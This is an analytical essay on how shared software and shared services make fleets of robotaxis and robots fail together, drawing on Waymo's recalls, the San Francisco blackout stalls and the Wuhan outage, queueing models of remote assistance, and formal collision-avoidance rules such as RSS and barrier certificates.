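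Human drivers illegally pass school buses too, but most don't get caught again. In FOX 7 Austin's *Austin ISD parents concerned after Waymo cars caught illegally passing school buses*, Assistant Chief Pickford said that about 98% of those who received a stop-arm violation in the district's first semester did not receive a second. Waymo is a repeat offender by that measure, though the comparison is a little unfair because its software was driving many cars on many streets and a person drives only one. Unlike ticketing a human driver, ticketing a Waymo changes no behaviour until engineers change the software in the whole fleet.

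### Closed freeway lanes

Waymo opened freeway rides to the public in November 2025. Waymo's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E035* (2026) lists construction-zone incidents that began the following spring. On 11 April 2026, a car in Phoenix drove past signs for a closed ramp and into a planned construction zone. Five more did so on 19 April. Waymo restricted freeway driving until it had improved the cars' ability to recognize closures. On 18 May, in the San Francisco Bay Area, seven cars drove between the cones marking closed lanes and into active construction.

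Waymo restricted freeway driving again the next day, and its public freeway service stopped. The company said that in the May incidents the software had failed to recognise the construction zone, had given too much priority to avoiding other hazards on the freeway, or both. In June Waymo recalled 3,871 vehicles, all of its cars that could drive on freeways without a human driver. It again estimated that 100% had the defect.

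The new software was meant to recognise construction zones better, rank them above other hazards and slow the car when it might be inside one. Waymo installed it between 16 and 29 June and began resuming freeway operations on 25 June. *California bans Waymo from freeways after work zone incursions* (Popa, 2026) dates the return of freeway rides to late July, so the 25 June date may refer to driving without passengers.

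The incursions resumed in the autumn. On 5 November, three Waymos drove into the same construction closure on US 101 near Burlingame, south of San Francisco. A day later, another tried to get past California Highway Patrol cars that were holding traffic on Interstate 280. Rivers (2026), in *Waymo Issues Two Important Safety Recalls On The Same Day*, reports that the car briefly drove onto the shoulder before the police blocked it.

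California's Department of Motor Vehicles then barred Waymo from operating or testing driverless cars on all of the state's freeways, effective 11 November. KQED's *‘Hazard to Public Safety’* quotes a statement in which the department called the freeway operations "an imminent hazard to public safety" because the cars kept entering active construction zones where people were working. The department said this had happened after the restrictions and corrections that followed the incidents of 18 May. The ban will remain until Waymo shows that it has taken effective corrective action.

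The order became public on 17 November, and Waymo paused freeway driving across the country. It had allowed it in five of its 13 operating areas (Aguilar Prieto, 2026, *Waymo pauses all US freeway operations of its self-driving cars*). On 19 November, Waymo filed a new recall for closed freeway lanes, covering 4,488 vehicles with its fifth- and sixth-generation systems. Rivers, citing the recall documents, counts eight closed-lane incidents between 1 October and 6 November and three more on 9 November. Waymo said none of them caused a collision or an injury. At the end of November, Waymo still had no final remedy, and its cars were still off freeways.

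The freeway failures were much more clustered in time than the school-bus ones. Of the 13 incidents that Waymo dated in its June recall, 12 happened on days with at least five. (The company also referred to unspecified "other events", so the real pattern may be less extreme.) A school bus pulls away after a minute or so, but a line of cones can stay in place all night, and every Waymo meets it with the same software. If one Waymo misreads the closure, the next is much more likely to do the same, whereas a human driver's mistake is only weak evidence that the next driver will make it too.

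Even so, seven cars are only about 0.2% of 3,871, so a simple beta-factor model, in which a shared cause always stops every unit, would describe this fault badly. The number of cars that fail together depends on how many drive through the closure before somebody intervenes, so it should rise as Waymo puts more cars on the same roads. It also depends on how consistently the software makes the mistake, but Waymo hasn't published how many of its cars met the same cones and correctly stayed out. If seven of 300 cars went in, small differences in position or traffic decided the outcome, but if seven of eight did, the fault was close to certain to occur anywhere with a similar layout.

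### The Airbus A320 action

Airliners offer a comparison from the same period, with stricter certification and a much larger fleet. On 30 October 2025, a JetBlue Airbus A320 pitched down without any command from its pilots, injuring several people on board. Airbus announced on 28 November that, according to its analysis of a recent event, intense solar radiation could corrupt data that the flight controls depend on. It asked airlines to take immediate precautions with about 6,000 A320-family aircraft.

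The European Union Aviation Safety Agency made the work compulsory with an emergency directive. The problem lay with one recent version of the software in the elevator and aileron computer, which turns the pilots' commands into movements of the control surfaces. The agency described a malfunction of this computer as a possible contributing factor. Most of the aircraft only had to go back to the previous software version, which took a few hours, but some needed different hardware. On 1 December Airbus said that fewer than 100 aircraft were still waiting.

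The latent fault was a weakness in the software's protection against corrupted data, and radiation was the trigger. A particle that upsets a chip in one aircraft does not affect others, so failures from this fault should be scattered and rare. A strong solar storm could raise the chance of failure for many aircraft at the same time, but there was no wave of A320s pitching down. The remedy, however, affected thousands of aircraft at once. Since they all had the same weakness, neither Airbus nor the regulators could tell which would fail next, and the safe choice was to fix all of them before they carried passengers again.

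Waymo similarly ended freeway service in five operating areas because of about a dozen incidents, mostly in small groups. This matters little as long as people can take another taxi or a slower road. A similar withdrawal would matter more in a city where robots made most deliveries to hospitals, because stopping them for safety could cut off supplies. A planner who counts only the failures caused directly by a fault will miss the loss of service from stopping a whole fleet.

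### Corrections reach every unit too

Shared software spreads corrections as widely as faults, which is a large advantage. Waymo installed its school-bus correction in 3,067 cars in 13 days and its first freeway correction in 3,871 cars in 14 days. Because it owns the cars, it didn't have to write to owners or wait for them to visit a dealer. Some fixes are finished before the public hears of the recall. On the same day as the second freeway recall, Waymo filed another recall, prompted by a collision, over how its cars respond to police officers directing traffic by hand. Claims Journal's *Waymo Recalls Self-Driving Cars Over Closed Freeway Lanes, Manual Traffic Control* (2026) reports that Waymo had completed that update on 6 November.

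How much this advantage is worth depends on whether failures are scattered. Suppose N cars share a fault, each car fails from it at a rate of r per day, engineers notice the pattern after k failures, and they then need T days to install a correction. The expected number of failures before the correction is about

k + N × r × T

If a fault causes one failure per 10,000 car-days, engineers notice it after five failures, and the correction takes 30 days, a fleet of 4,000 cars would have 17 failures, five before the engineers notice and 12 during the correction. Without a correction, the fleet would have about 146 failures a year for as long as the cars stayed in service. With 20,000 cars, the engineers would notice in two and a half days instead of twelve and a half, but the total would rise to 65 because more cars would be driving with the fault during the 30-day correction.

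The formula assumes that failures happen one by one, which isn't true of failures triggered by a date, and those give engineers no warning. The school-bus failures did happen one by one, and Waymo's monitoring picked up a case that hadn't led to a citation. The freeway fault was in between, because five or seven cars could make the same mistake in a day. That is too fast for a software correction but perhaps slow enough for an operator to keep the other cars off that stretch of road. Waymo's June changes included better identification of planned construction zones and more scope for remote assistance when a car enters one.

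An operator can also disable an ability in every car before anyone understands the fault, as Waymo has done twice in 2026 with freeway driving. This is a blunt measure, but it works quickly and doesn't depend on a correct diagnosis.

Every freeway-capable car had the new software by the end of June, but cars were entering closed lanes again by October. The correction may have been too narrow, or the autumn incidents may have had a separate cause. Either way, all the cars shared the remaining weakness as well as the improvement. A correction can also introduce a new fault, because it is itself a software change. The school-bus fault arrived with an update that Waymo presumably made to improve the cars' predictions.

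### What the crash record can show

The software with these faults also has a very good crash record. Waymo's reported rates imply about 182 injury crashes over the 271.3 million driverless miles to June 2026, while human drivers in the same areas would have had about 1,023. For serious-injury crashes, the figures are about three and 57, a 95% reduction.

Three serious crashes is a small count, and the published rate behind it is rounded. But even if the expected number over this distance were about nine, roughly the upper end of a 95% confidence interval for a count of three, that would still be about 85% fewer than for human drivers. The comparison comes from Waymo itself and could be off if the human benchmark doesn't match the roads and hours its cars drive, though a modest mismatch wouldn't close a gap this wide.

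Any assessment of joint failures also has to count the large, continuing benefit of fewer crashes. At four million miles a week, the same rates imply that Waymo's cars have about 645 fewer injury crashes a year than human drivers would, and about 42 fewer serious ones. If a fault in the shared software caused 100 serious crashes in one day, once every ten years on average, it would add an average of ten serious crashes a year. The fleet would still have about 32 fewer serious crashes a year than human drivers, so a city considering only expected harm would be right to keep the robotaxis.

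The city couldn't tell from the crash record whether it was running that risk, because an event expected once in ten years has about a 74% chance of not happening in any three-year period. Driving more miles in those three years would reduce the uncertainty about ordinary crashes, but would do much less to reveal a fault triggered only on rare days.

Near misses are more informative about shared faults than crash rates, which leave them out. Waymo reported no collisions from the closed-lane incidents or the school-bus fault, so they add nothing to its injury rate. Counts of such events by date, place and software version would let outsiders see whether failures were clustering and whether a fix had worked. NHTSA holds some of these data for the school-bus cases, but Bot Mutiny notes that the agency's public summary marks the total as confidential.

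## Shared services and simultaneous safe stops

Cars from one fleet can also stop at the same time without any fault in their driving software, because they rely on the same outside services and respond in the same way, usually by stopping, when one is missing. SAE J3016, the car industry's standard vocabulary for automated driving, calls this stopped state a minimal risk condition. Its purpose is "to reduce the risk of a crash", as Brettin, Salem and colleagues note in *Teleoperation Operational Design Domain based on Minimal Risk Maneuver Capability* (2026), so a car that stops safely meets the definition even if it is in front of an ambulance.

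When a single self-driving car meets a situation it can't handle, stopping is reasonable. A stationary car can't run anyone over, other drivers can see its hazard lights and go round it, and someone can retrieve it. Tandon, Tapia Lopez and colleagues (2026), in *When Stopping Fails*, point out that this assumes the surroundings can adapt to a stationary vehicle. That assumption gets weaker with every car that stops nearby, because stopped cars take up the room other drivers need to get past.

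Stopping isn't always safe, even for a single car. Brettin and colleagues describe an earlier simulation in which a remotely driven car loses its connection on a city street and brakes in a straight line with another vehicle behind it. They judged this response unsafe under the simulation's assumptions. *Automated vehicles* (Kröger and Brettin, 2026) describes the minimal risk condition as merely the least risky state available.

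Kröger and Brettin also compiled nearly 30 reasons why a car might have to stop, including a lost radio link, flooding, flash ice and temporary roadworks. Many of these would affect every car in a district. They found that laws and standards describe how a car should stop but hardly cover how it should start again. One standard, ISO 23793-1, always requires human interaction before a car resumes driving. This is a sensible precaution for one car, but if 500 cars stop at once, each one has to wait for a person.

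### What the cars share

| Service | What cars use it for | Which cars lose it together |
|---|---|---|
| Cloud servers | Dispatch, monitoring, instructions | Possibly all of an operator's cars in a city or country |
| Mobile network | Contact with servers and remote staff | Cars in one area that use the same carrier |
| Satellite positioning | Location and accurate time | All receivers within range of a jammer, or far more if the satellites fail |
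| Maps | Lanes, signals, permitted areas | Cars with the same map version in the affected area |
| Electric power | Charging, and indirectly traffic lights and phone masts | Cars in one district or region |
| Remote staff | Answers when a car is unsure | The whole fleet, in every city that the staff serve |

Robotaxis have lost several of these shared services before. In August 2023, about ten cars belonging to Cruise, then General Motors' robotaxi company, stopped at once in San Francisco's North Beach. Tandon and colleagues note that the cars bunched together in the travel lanes of narrow streets and couldn't clear the road. Cruise blamed a large event for overloading the mobile network. City officials had reported dozens of robotaxi standstills in the preceding months, according to Fortune. In August 2024, a map fault led Apollo Go, the robotaxi service of the Chinese internet company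 Baidu, to suspend operations in Wuhan (FintecDaily, *用户实测萝卜快跑武汉部分区域可呼叫车辆，停摆四个月后重启*, 2026).

The services also depend on one another. During the San Francisco blackout, a single substation fire disabled traffic lights and cut power to some of Waymo's facilities. Axios' *Power outage shows the robotaxi risk in emergencies* (2025) reports that the fire also knocked out cellular networks.

### The San Francisco blackout

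The fire, on 20 December 2025, left nearly a third of San Francisco without power. Waymo's cars treat a dark traffic signal as a four-way stop, but they sometimes send a remote assistant a request to confirm that it is safe to go, and wait for a reply. Waymo had introduced these checks as a precaution in its early days and had not yet adapted them to a much larger fleet. Waymo's *Autonomously navigating the real world* reports that its cars crossed more than 7,000 dark signals that day.

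Waymo (2026) reported in a January filing to the California Public Utilities Commission that some traffic signals were out by noon, but that its cars had no notable trouble with them for several hours. At about 3 pm, Waymo began calling cars back because of the power cuts at its facilities. At about 5 pm, confirmation requests rose well above normal, answers slowed, and some cars stood waiting at dark junctions. Waymo suspended the service at about 5:55 pm.

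Between noon and 11 pm, 829 Waymos spent time in the affected area. They made 1,593 stops of at least two minutes that met the regulator's definition of a stoppage, in which a car can't proceed without outside help. That averages about two stops per car, so SFCTA, the county's transportation authority, counts some cars more than once when it writes of more than 1,500 stalled robotaxis. More than 96% of the stops ended with the car driving on by itself. SFCTA counts at least 63 cases in which someone had to retrieve the car.

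Some of the stops had other causes, such as ordinary congestion. Even if every one had been at a dark signal, the cars would have made fewer than 23 long stops for every 100 dark signals they crossed, so a test of one car at one dark junction would probably have gone well. Across the fleet, the stops add up to at least 53 hours. The true total is probably higher, but Waymo declined to tell city supervisors how long its cars had obstructed traffic.

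Axios' *Waymo stays mum on stalled robotaxi numbers and blackout timeline* (2026) reports that Waymo told the regulator stalled cars had obstructed first responders in a "small number of instances". SFCTA says at least three cars directly hindered emergency services. They delayed an ambulance by 40 minutes and got in the way of firefighters responding to two fires, including the one at the substation.

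City staff also struggled to reach Waymo. Mary Ellen Carroll of the city's emergency department told a hearing in March 2026 that they had called its hotline for first responders 31 times and that one caller was on hold for 53 minutes (reported by The Voice of San Francisco). Waymo blamed the slow hotline on the surge in requests from its cars, so the overload that kept cars waiting also made it harder for the city to get them moved.

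Philip Koopman, an emeritus professor at Carnegie Mellon University who specialises in self-driving safety, told Fortune that this did not look like a software failure in the cars. He called it an "operational management failure", because Waymo couldn't help so many cars at once, and thought the company should have suspended service as soon as the trouble started. This seems mostly right, but the rule that made the cars ask for confirmation was part of their design. Waymo can now mark a region as blacked out so that cars there ask less often, and a sudden rise in requests about dark signals now sets off an alert.

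*On Waymo's Traffic Jams*, Smith's analysis for Stanford's Center for Internet and Society, considers several possible causes of the jams. The cars might have lost their wireless connection, rejected the advice they received, or waited because Waymo managed the queue of requests badly. Waymo's explanation, a backlog of requests, best fits a badly managed or understaffed queue, though there could have been connection problems too. Smith also noticed that some robotaxis were blocking others. Staff may then need to free one car before their answer to the next can help, which is difficult if the system handles each car separately.

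### A queue with a fixed number of cars

A simple model shows how a backlog like this can arise. The numbers are illustrative, not Waymo's. Suppose 500 cars share 25 remote staff and each request takes one minute to answer.

If each car requests help once an hour, the staff receive about eight requests a minute and could answer 25 a minute. At any moment, about eight cars are standing still while getting an answer. The chance that all 25 staff are busy is roughly one in a million, so cars almost never wait for someone to become free.

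Now suppose a blackout makes every car ask for help after every five minutes of driving. If all 500 cars are driving, they send 100 requests a minute, 75 more than the staff can answer. A waiting car isn't driving, so it sends no new requests. The queue therefore stops growing once the cars still driving send requests only as fast as the staff can answer them.

The staff answer 25 requests a minute. Each car sends a request every five minutes while driving, so 25 × 5 = 125 driving cars send 25 requests a minute. The other 375 cars are stopped, with 25 getting an answer and 350 waiting for one. Since 25 cars leave the queue each minute, the average wait is 350/25 = 14 minutes.

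More generally, let N be the number of cars, c the number of staff, s the minutes needed per request and D the minutes of driving between requests. When the staff are always busy,

cars driving = (c/s) × D

average wait = N × s/c − D − s

The staff are busy nearly all the time once N is clearly above (c/s) × (D + s). With these numbers, that happens when D falls below 19 minutes.

| Driving time between requests | Cars driving | Cars standing still | Average wait |
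|---|---|---|---|
| 60 minutes | 492 | 8 | Almost none |
| 30 minutes | 484 | 16 | Almost none |
| 10 minutes | 250 | 250 | 9 minutes |
| 5 minutes | 125 | 375 | 14 minutes |
| 2 minutes | 50 | 450 | 17 minutes |

The share of staff who are busy would be a better early sign of trouble than waiting times. When the time between requests falls from 60 to 30 minutes, that share rises from 33% to 65%, but the wait barely changes.

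The first formula doesn't contain N, so once the staff are overloaded, adding cars only makes the queue longer. With 1,000 cars, 125 would still be driving and 875 would be standing still. If the operator instead took 350 of the 500 cars off the road, about 120 of the remaining 150 would be driving at any moment (slightly fewer than 125 because requests arrive unevenly), and about 30 would be standing still. This supports Koopman's case for suspending service early, as an overloaded operator can withdraw most of its fleet and keep almost as many cars driving.

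The model's estimates are probably too optimistic for a real blackout. It assumes that a car can drive off as soon as staff answer its request, but another robotaxi may be in the way. Staff may also need longer to understand a chaotic junction. If each request took two minutes, only about 62 cars would be driving, and the average wait would be 33 minutes. The order in which staff answer requests doesn't affect these averages, but it does affect the harm, because a car blocking a fire station does more harm than one waiting at the kerb.

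Waymo's *Advice not control* (2026) reports that about 70 remote assistance agents were on duty worldwide at any time in February 2026, for a fleet of 3,000 vehicles. That is about 43 cars per agent, compared with 20 in the example, although some of the cars would have been parked or charging. A surge of requests in San Francisco could also slow answers to cars in other cities, if the same agents serve them all. Outsiders can't calculate how close Waymo is to overload because the rate of requests is not public. Axios' *Senator calls for federal oversight of remote helpers for autonomous vehicles* (2026) reports that seven companies answered a US senator's questions about remote assistance, and none disclosed how often its staff intervene.

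Estimates of how many staff a fleet needs often assume that cars ask for help independently. *Large-Area Emergency Lockdowns with Automated Driving Systems* (2024) cites an estimate by Goodall that 19,072 remote operators working in shifts could support all driving in the United States if each car needed five minutes of help once every 397 hours. But a lockdown that led to 147,000 simultaneous requests would overwhelm them. *How to Staff When Customers Arrive in Batches* (2019) allows for requests that arrive in groups. With groups of 500, the calculated staffing level falls to one operator per car or fewer by the time the fleet reaches 1,000 cars. Staffing fully for the worst hour could therefore cost a fleet company much of what it saves by having no drivers.

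### The Wuhan stoppage

On 31 March 2026, many of Apollo Go's robotaxis stopped on the roads of Wuhan. Police began receiving reports at 8:57 pm, according to Caixin Global's *Baidu's Apollo Go Robotaxis Suffer Mass Malfunction on Wuhan Roads* (2026). Early the next morning, they announced a suspected system failure and said that nobody was hurt. The cause was still under investigation. In a video published by a Shanghai news outlet, a traffic police officer said that at least 100 cars were involved, according to Reuters' *Baidu robotaxi outage in Wuhan caused by 'system failure', police say* (2026).

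Press coverage gives a more specific explanation. 凤凰网's *萝卜快跑武汉“趴窝”百日* (2026), published 100 days after the Wuhan outage, reports that 80 to 100 cars lost contact with Baidu's cloud platform, which triggered their minimal-risk strategy and made them stop where they were. It also reports that several drivers behind them couldn't avoid a rear-end collision. Wang (2026), in *Baidu robotaxi outage in Wuhan exposes system fragility at scale*, is more cautious and attributes the reports of collisions to videos circulating online.

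Zhu Xichan, a professor at Tongji University, told Wang that a broken link between the cars and the servers was more likely than a failure of the driving software, because so many cars had stopped at the same time. This is plausible, but a bad update or a wrong command from the servers could also stop many cars at once.

One passenger, Lu Guanggu, was on an elevated section of a ring road when his car stopped. The app still showed the trip as active, and nobody answered his calls to customer service. About half an hour later, an automated message in the car gave a "network issue" as the cause. He could open the doors but stayed inside because of the traffic. His 20-minute trip took nearly two hours. Lu said the car left the main carriageway only after its emergency call system responded. The car could apparently still move, so a fallback that took it out of the traffic sooner may have been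 possible.

Baidu's customer service confirmed on 1 April that the company had suspended Apollo Go throughout Wuhan. *La Chine autorise de nouveau la circulation des robotaxis* (San Vicente, 2026) reports that national authorities also suspended robotaxi authorisations for several months. In early August, passengers could again book cars in three outlying districts, though FintecDaily found that some passengers in one district waited a long time without getting a car. By early September, Baidu had not published the exact cause or explained what it had changed. Its user terms, updated on 18 August, list network, communication and power failures among the known risks that passengers accept when they book.

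If the cars did lose their link to the cloud, extra remote staff could not have helped as they might have in San Francisco, because they could not have connected to the cars. A summary on Caixin Global's page puts the Wuhan fleet at more than 1,000 cars in late 2024, so perhaps only a tenth of it stopped, and it would be useful to know why. The other cars may have used different servers or a different mobile carrier, or they may have been parked.

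### Alternatives to stopping

A car that is unsure at a dark junction could drive on using its own judgment. Waymo moved in this direction after the blackout, and a draft Chinese national standard would require cars to handle a lost connection using their own systems. Driving on reduces the delay for everyone behind the car but increases the risk to people crossing in front of it. If each unconfirmed crossing had a 1 in 100,000 chance of causing a crash, 7,000 crossings would cause 0.07 crashes on average. A city might well accept that risk to avoid a 40-minute ambulance delay. But the true risk could be much higher, and a mistake in the shared software could recur at every similar junction.

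This is harder when police direct traffic by hand, as they did at some junctions during the blackout. A car that treated every dark signal as a four-way stop might have driven against their instructions. Hogan's *Waymo Is Recalling Its Robotaxis* describes Waymo's November 2026 recall over intersections under manual control, which suggests that the problem remained almost a year later.

Zhu thinks the Wuhan cars should ideally have pulled over, which lets a car wait for an answer without blocking a lane. Smith has argued for years that the definition of a minimal risk condition should include a minimum standard that any stop must meet. In Smith's view, a car that pauses in a traffic lane where a human driver wouldn't should arguably not count as level 4, the category for cars that can handle their own fallback.

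But to pull over, a car has to keep driving after something has gone wrong, which moves some of the risk to cyclists, pedestrians and anyone close to the car. In October 2023, a human driver in San Francisco knocked a pedestrian into the path of a Cruise car. The Cruise car hit her and stopped, then tried to pull over and dragged her about 20 feet. A car may also stop in a bad place. Tandon and colleagues list several robotaxis in Austin that pulled over in severe weather in 2024 and partly blocked traffic, including on a ramp. Kerb space can also run out, since at six metres per car, the 375 stationary cars in the queue example would need more than two kilometres of it.

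Withdrawing the fleet early protects other road users but leaves passengers without a ride. San Francisco's rail service was also reduced on the night of the blackout, so some people may have had few other ways home. Waymo told the March hearing that it hadn't cancelled trips immediately because it wanted passengers to reach their destinations safely. Withdrawn cars also have to drive back through the same dark junctions, to depots that may have no power. Waymo told its cars to pull over, then brought them back in waves.

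How much an earlier withdrawal would have helped depends on when the trouble began. By Waymo's account, the surge started about 55 minutes before the suspension, so suspending at the first sign of it would have stopped the service less than an hour sooner. Carroll told the hearing that the city had problems with the cars "almost immediately", which would mean Waymo had more time to act. Waiting too long can also create extra work. After the fireworks on 4 July 2026, dozens of Waymos stalled in San Francisco's gridlock, and crews had to tow several that ran out of battery (Popa (2026), *Waymo robotaxis stalled and caught fire on July 4*).

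*Waymo pauses service in San Francisco after robotaxis get stuck* (Campbell, 2026) reports that in November 2026 Waymo again paused its San Francisco service only after several cars had got stuck on flooded streets and caused traffic jams. Storms are usually forecast, but Koopman worries about an earthquake, which could leave thousands of robotaxis blocking the roads. There would be no time to withdraw them beforehand, and the mobile network might fail too, so getting out of the way of ambulances would depend on what each car could do by itself.

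## When safe units make a safe group: the formal conditions

A warehouse has an upper floor that can hold 3,000 kg. Its operator buys robots that weigh at most 200 kg, including their loads, and sends 20 of them upstairs. Each robot stays within its limit, but together they can put 4,000 kg on the floor.

A safety property is compositional if a group is guaranteed to have it whenever every member has it. Some properties are trivially compositional. If no robot exceeds two metres per second, nothing in the fleet does. Limits on something that the robots share need arithmetic. If robot i can weigh anything up to b_i and the group must stay within B, the individual limits guarantee the group limit only if

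b_1 + b_2 + … + b_n ≤ B

If the sum is larger, the robots can exceed the group limit even when each stays within its own. The operator could send up 15 robots, or keep all 20 and lower each robot's limit to 150 kg. The same calculation applies to the current that charging robots draw from one cable, and to the force that several robots exert on one person.

The condition covers everything that could happen, including cases far from the usual one. If a robot typically weighs 120 kg, 20 of them weigh 2,400 kg, and the floor may hold them for years. If it gives way, it will probably do so on a busy day, when all the robots carry full loads for the same reason.

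Collisions are harder to treat this way, because whether two vehicles collide depends on how each responds to the other. But researchers have proved that certain rules prevent collisions in groups of any size.

### A following rule for every car

The best-known rules of this kind are Responsibility-Sensitive Safety (RSS), from the driving-technology company Mobileye. In *On a Formal Model of Safe and Scalable Self-driving Cars*, Shalev-Shwartz, Shammah and Shashua (2017) wanted a proof of safety because they thought test driving could never be enough. They estimated that showing a car causes at most one death per billion hours would take about 30 billion miles of driving, and that any change to the planning software would mean starting again.

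Their simplest rule says how far a car must stay behind the one in front. The minimum distance is

d_min = v_r ρ + ½ a_accel ρ² + (v_r + ρ a_accel)² / (2 a_min) − v_f² / (2 a_max)

or zero if the result is negative. Here v_r is the speed of the rear car and v_f the speed of the front car. The response time ρ is how long the rear car takes to start braking, and a_accel is the most it might accelerate during that time. The rear car then brakes at a rate of at least a_min, while the front car brakes at a rate of at most a_max. The first three terms add up to the distance the rear car needs to stop, and the last is the distance the front car covers while stopping.

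Suppose both cars travel at 20 metres per second (72 km/h), with ρ = 0.5 s, a_accel = 2 m/s², a_min = 4 m/s² and a_max = 8 m/s². The rear car may speed up to 21 m/s and cover 10.25 metres before it brakes, then another 55.1 metres while braking. The front car covers 25 metres while braking, so the gap must be at least 40.4 metres.

The proof that this prevents collisions goes through the journey phase by phase. While the gap is larger than d_min, the cars can't be touching. When it shrinks to d_min, the rear car must start braking within the response time and continue until the gap is safe again or the car has stopped. Because d_min is defined to give the rear car enough room to stop if the front car brakes no harder than a_max, the cars can't collide during this phase. A stopped car may not set off again until the gap is safe. Once the gap is safe, the same argument applies to the next phase,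 so the cars never collide.

Each car works out separately how it must respond to every other car, then obeys the strictest result. This works because each response sets a maximum on the car's acceleration, so the lowest maximum satisfies them all. Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues point out that a small change could break this method. If a car also had to speed up when someone approached fast from behind, it could have to accelerate and brake at the same time. Engineers would then have to analyse all the cars together.

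A similar rule covers sideways distance, and Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues prove that if every car on a multi-lane road follows both rules, there are no collisions. At junctions and merges, the rules' requirements can conflict because the lanes point in different directions, so RSS adds right-of-way rules. *Slow Down, Move Over* (2023) confirmed the rule for following distance with a theorem prover, a program that checks every step of a proof, and also showed that the distance is optimal.

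### What the proof takes for granted

The distance depends heavily on the assumed values, as small changes to the example show.

| Assumption | Minimum gap at 72 km/h |
|---|---|
| As above | 40 m |
| Front car can brake at 10 m/s² instead of 8 | 45 m |
| Response takes 1 second instead of 0.5 | 57 m |
| Rear car can brake at only 3 m/s² instead of 4 | 59 m |
| Front car can stop instantly | 65 m |

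If the rear car keeps the 40-metre gap and the front car brakes at 10 m/s² after all, the rear car can hit it at about 23 km/h. A car cannot determine exactly how hard the one in front can brake. Treating every car ahead as if it stood still would be safest, but Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues say this would prevent a normal flow of traffic. They want regulators to set the values that cars assume.

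In a fleet, a wrong value would be wrong in every car. Road conditions can also make a correct value wrong for many cars at once. Rain and snow lengthen braking distances, as *A Comprehensive Safety Metric to Evaluate Perception in Autonomous Systems* (2025) notes, and they affect every car in the area. *Extending Responsibility-Sensitive Safety for the Assessment of Offloaded Autonomous Driving Services* (2026) applies RSS to driving functions that run on computers outside the vehicle. A slow network would then add to the response time, ρ, of every car that depends on it.

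*ScenePilot* (2026) describes the formula's distances as intentionally conservative. A collision happens only in the unlucky case where the rear car is accelerating when the front car brakes hard, and then brakes only gently itself. A perception fault is more serious, because no margin helps a car that fails to detect the vehicle ahead. *A Comprehensive Safety Metric to Evaluate Perception in Autonomous Systems* points out that such a car can't be relied on to keep its distance.

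The theorem also requires everyone to comply, which human drivers don't. Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues give the example of a car in the middle lane of a busy highway with other cars on all sides. It cannot ensure that no other car will hit it, and it could avoid such situations only by staying in the car park. For a single car, RSS therefore guarantees only that the car will not cause an accident.

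Finally, the theorem covers only collisions. A robotaxi that stands at a dark junction for ten minutes complies with the car-following rule the whole time, and so does a fleet that has blocked every road in a district. The theorem also doesn't cover string stability, which is whether braking gets gentler or harsher as it passes down a line of cars.

### Sharing the duty to brake

Robots on an open floor have no lanes to keep them in order. Wang, Ames and Egerstedt (2017), in *Safety Barrier Certificates for Collisions-Free Multirobot Systems*, developed a method for them that also works pair by pair. If robots i and j can accelerate or brake at up to α_i and α_j, and must never be closer than D, they are safe as long as

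distance − (closing speed)² / (2(α_i + α_j)) ≥ D

The fraction is how much closer the two robots get if both brake as hard as they can. For example, suppose one robot can brake at 1 m/s² and the other at 3 m/s², they approach each other at 2 m/s, and D is 0.3 metres. They get 0.5 metres closer while braking, so they have to be at least 0.8 metres apart.

To keep meeting this condition, the robots track a margin h, which is the highest closing speed from which they could still brake in time minus their actual closing speed. A safety barrier certificate requires that h never shrink faster than γh³, where γ is a positive constant. When h is large, this limit barely restricts the robots. As h approaches zero, the rate at which it may shrink also approaches zero, so h can't become negative and robots that start safe stay safe.

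The requirement works out as a ceiling b on how hard the two robots together may accelerate towards each other. If a_i and a_j are their accelerations towards each other, then

a_i + a_j ≤ b

When b is negative, they have to accelerate apart, which for approaching robots usually means braking. Without a central computer, neither robot knows what the other is about to do. Wang and colleagues solve this by dividing b in proportion to ability:

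a_i ≤ b × α_i/(α_i + α_j) and a_j ≤ b × α_j/(α_i + α_j)

The two shares add up to b, so if each robot respects its own share, the pair respects the ceiling. The arithmetic is the same as for the warehouse floor, except that the method sets the individual limits so that they add up to b. If b is −2 m/s² in the example, the weaker robot must contribute 0.5 m/s² and the more agile one 1.5 m/s².

Each robot calculates its share of the ceiling for every robot nearby. It then chooses the permitted acceleration closest to the one its task requires. The method can therefore be added to almost any existing control program. *Safe, Remote-Access Swarm Robotics Research on the Robotarium* (2016) describes a laboratory that uses barrier certificates to let outsiders run their own code on its robots. The certificates change users' commands only when a collision is imminent.

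Wang and colleagues tested their method on eight small wheeled robots swapping places across a confined area. The robots' task program did not account for the other robots and would have made them collide in the middle, but with the certificates they all crossed without colliding. The calculation also scales well. In a simulation with 100 robots, each robot needed about 8 milliseconds per step to compute its action, while a central computer needed 238 milliseconds for the whole group. However, without central coordination, the certificates intervened earlier and the robots moved more slowly in the crowd.

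To compute its share of the duty to avoid collisions, a robot has to know how well its neighbour can brake. That is easy in a fleet of identical robots but harder when robots from several makers share a floor. *Safety Barrier Certificates for Heterogeneous Multi-Robot Systems* (Wang, Ames and Egerstedt, 2016) compares three ways of dividing the duty. Two require the neighbour's acceleration limit. With the third, robots can estimate what they don't know about their neighbours from their own measurements, but an estimate may be out of date if a neighbour's brakes have just failed.

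A subtler problem is that three robots may have no solution as a group even when each pair has one. When two robots close in on a third from opposite sides, the third may have to accelerate away from both, which is impossible. Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues avoided this kind of conflict by never requiring a car to accelerate away from the one behind it. Wang and colleagues instead add an emergency mode in which a robot with no permitted action brakes to a standstill. To ensure that braking is always safe, the robots have to keep larger distances in normal operation. In a simulation with two robots, this stricter version overrode the task program for 5.4 seconds, compared with 4.5 seconds for the basic one.

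### Deadlock

Two robots meet head-on and want to swap places. As they get closer, the limit on their accelerations falls, and both slow down and stop. Each robot's task still requires it to go forward, but the closest acceleration to the one required that it is permitted is zero, so neither moves again unless something disturbs them. Wang and colleagues call this a deadlock, meaning that a robot stands still although its task program commands it to move.

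Symmetry makes deadlock more likely. A talk abstract from Carnegie Mellon University's *PhD Speaking Qualifier* describes an analysis in which symmetrical positions lead robots with this type of controller into deadlock. Deadlock can also involve more than two robots, for example when two neighbours block a robot from the left and the right.

Small random movements might not help, because the robots could keep getting in each other's way. Wang and colleagues instead had every stuck robot shift to the same side, as in a traffic rule, so that the robots circled clockwise around each other and then continued. They prove that this gets a robot moving again whenever it has some room to move, but it doesn't help a robot with no permitted action. The robots may also end up in a livelock, moving without ever reaching their goals.

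The robots must all follow the same traffic rule for it to work. If one robot passes on the left and the other on the right, both move towards the same wall and block each other again. Shared software helps here, but robots from two makers on the same floor need an agreed convention.

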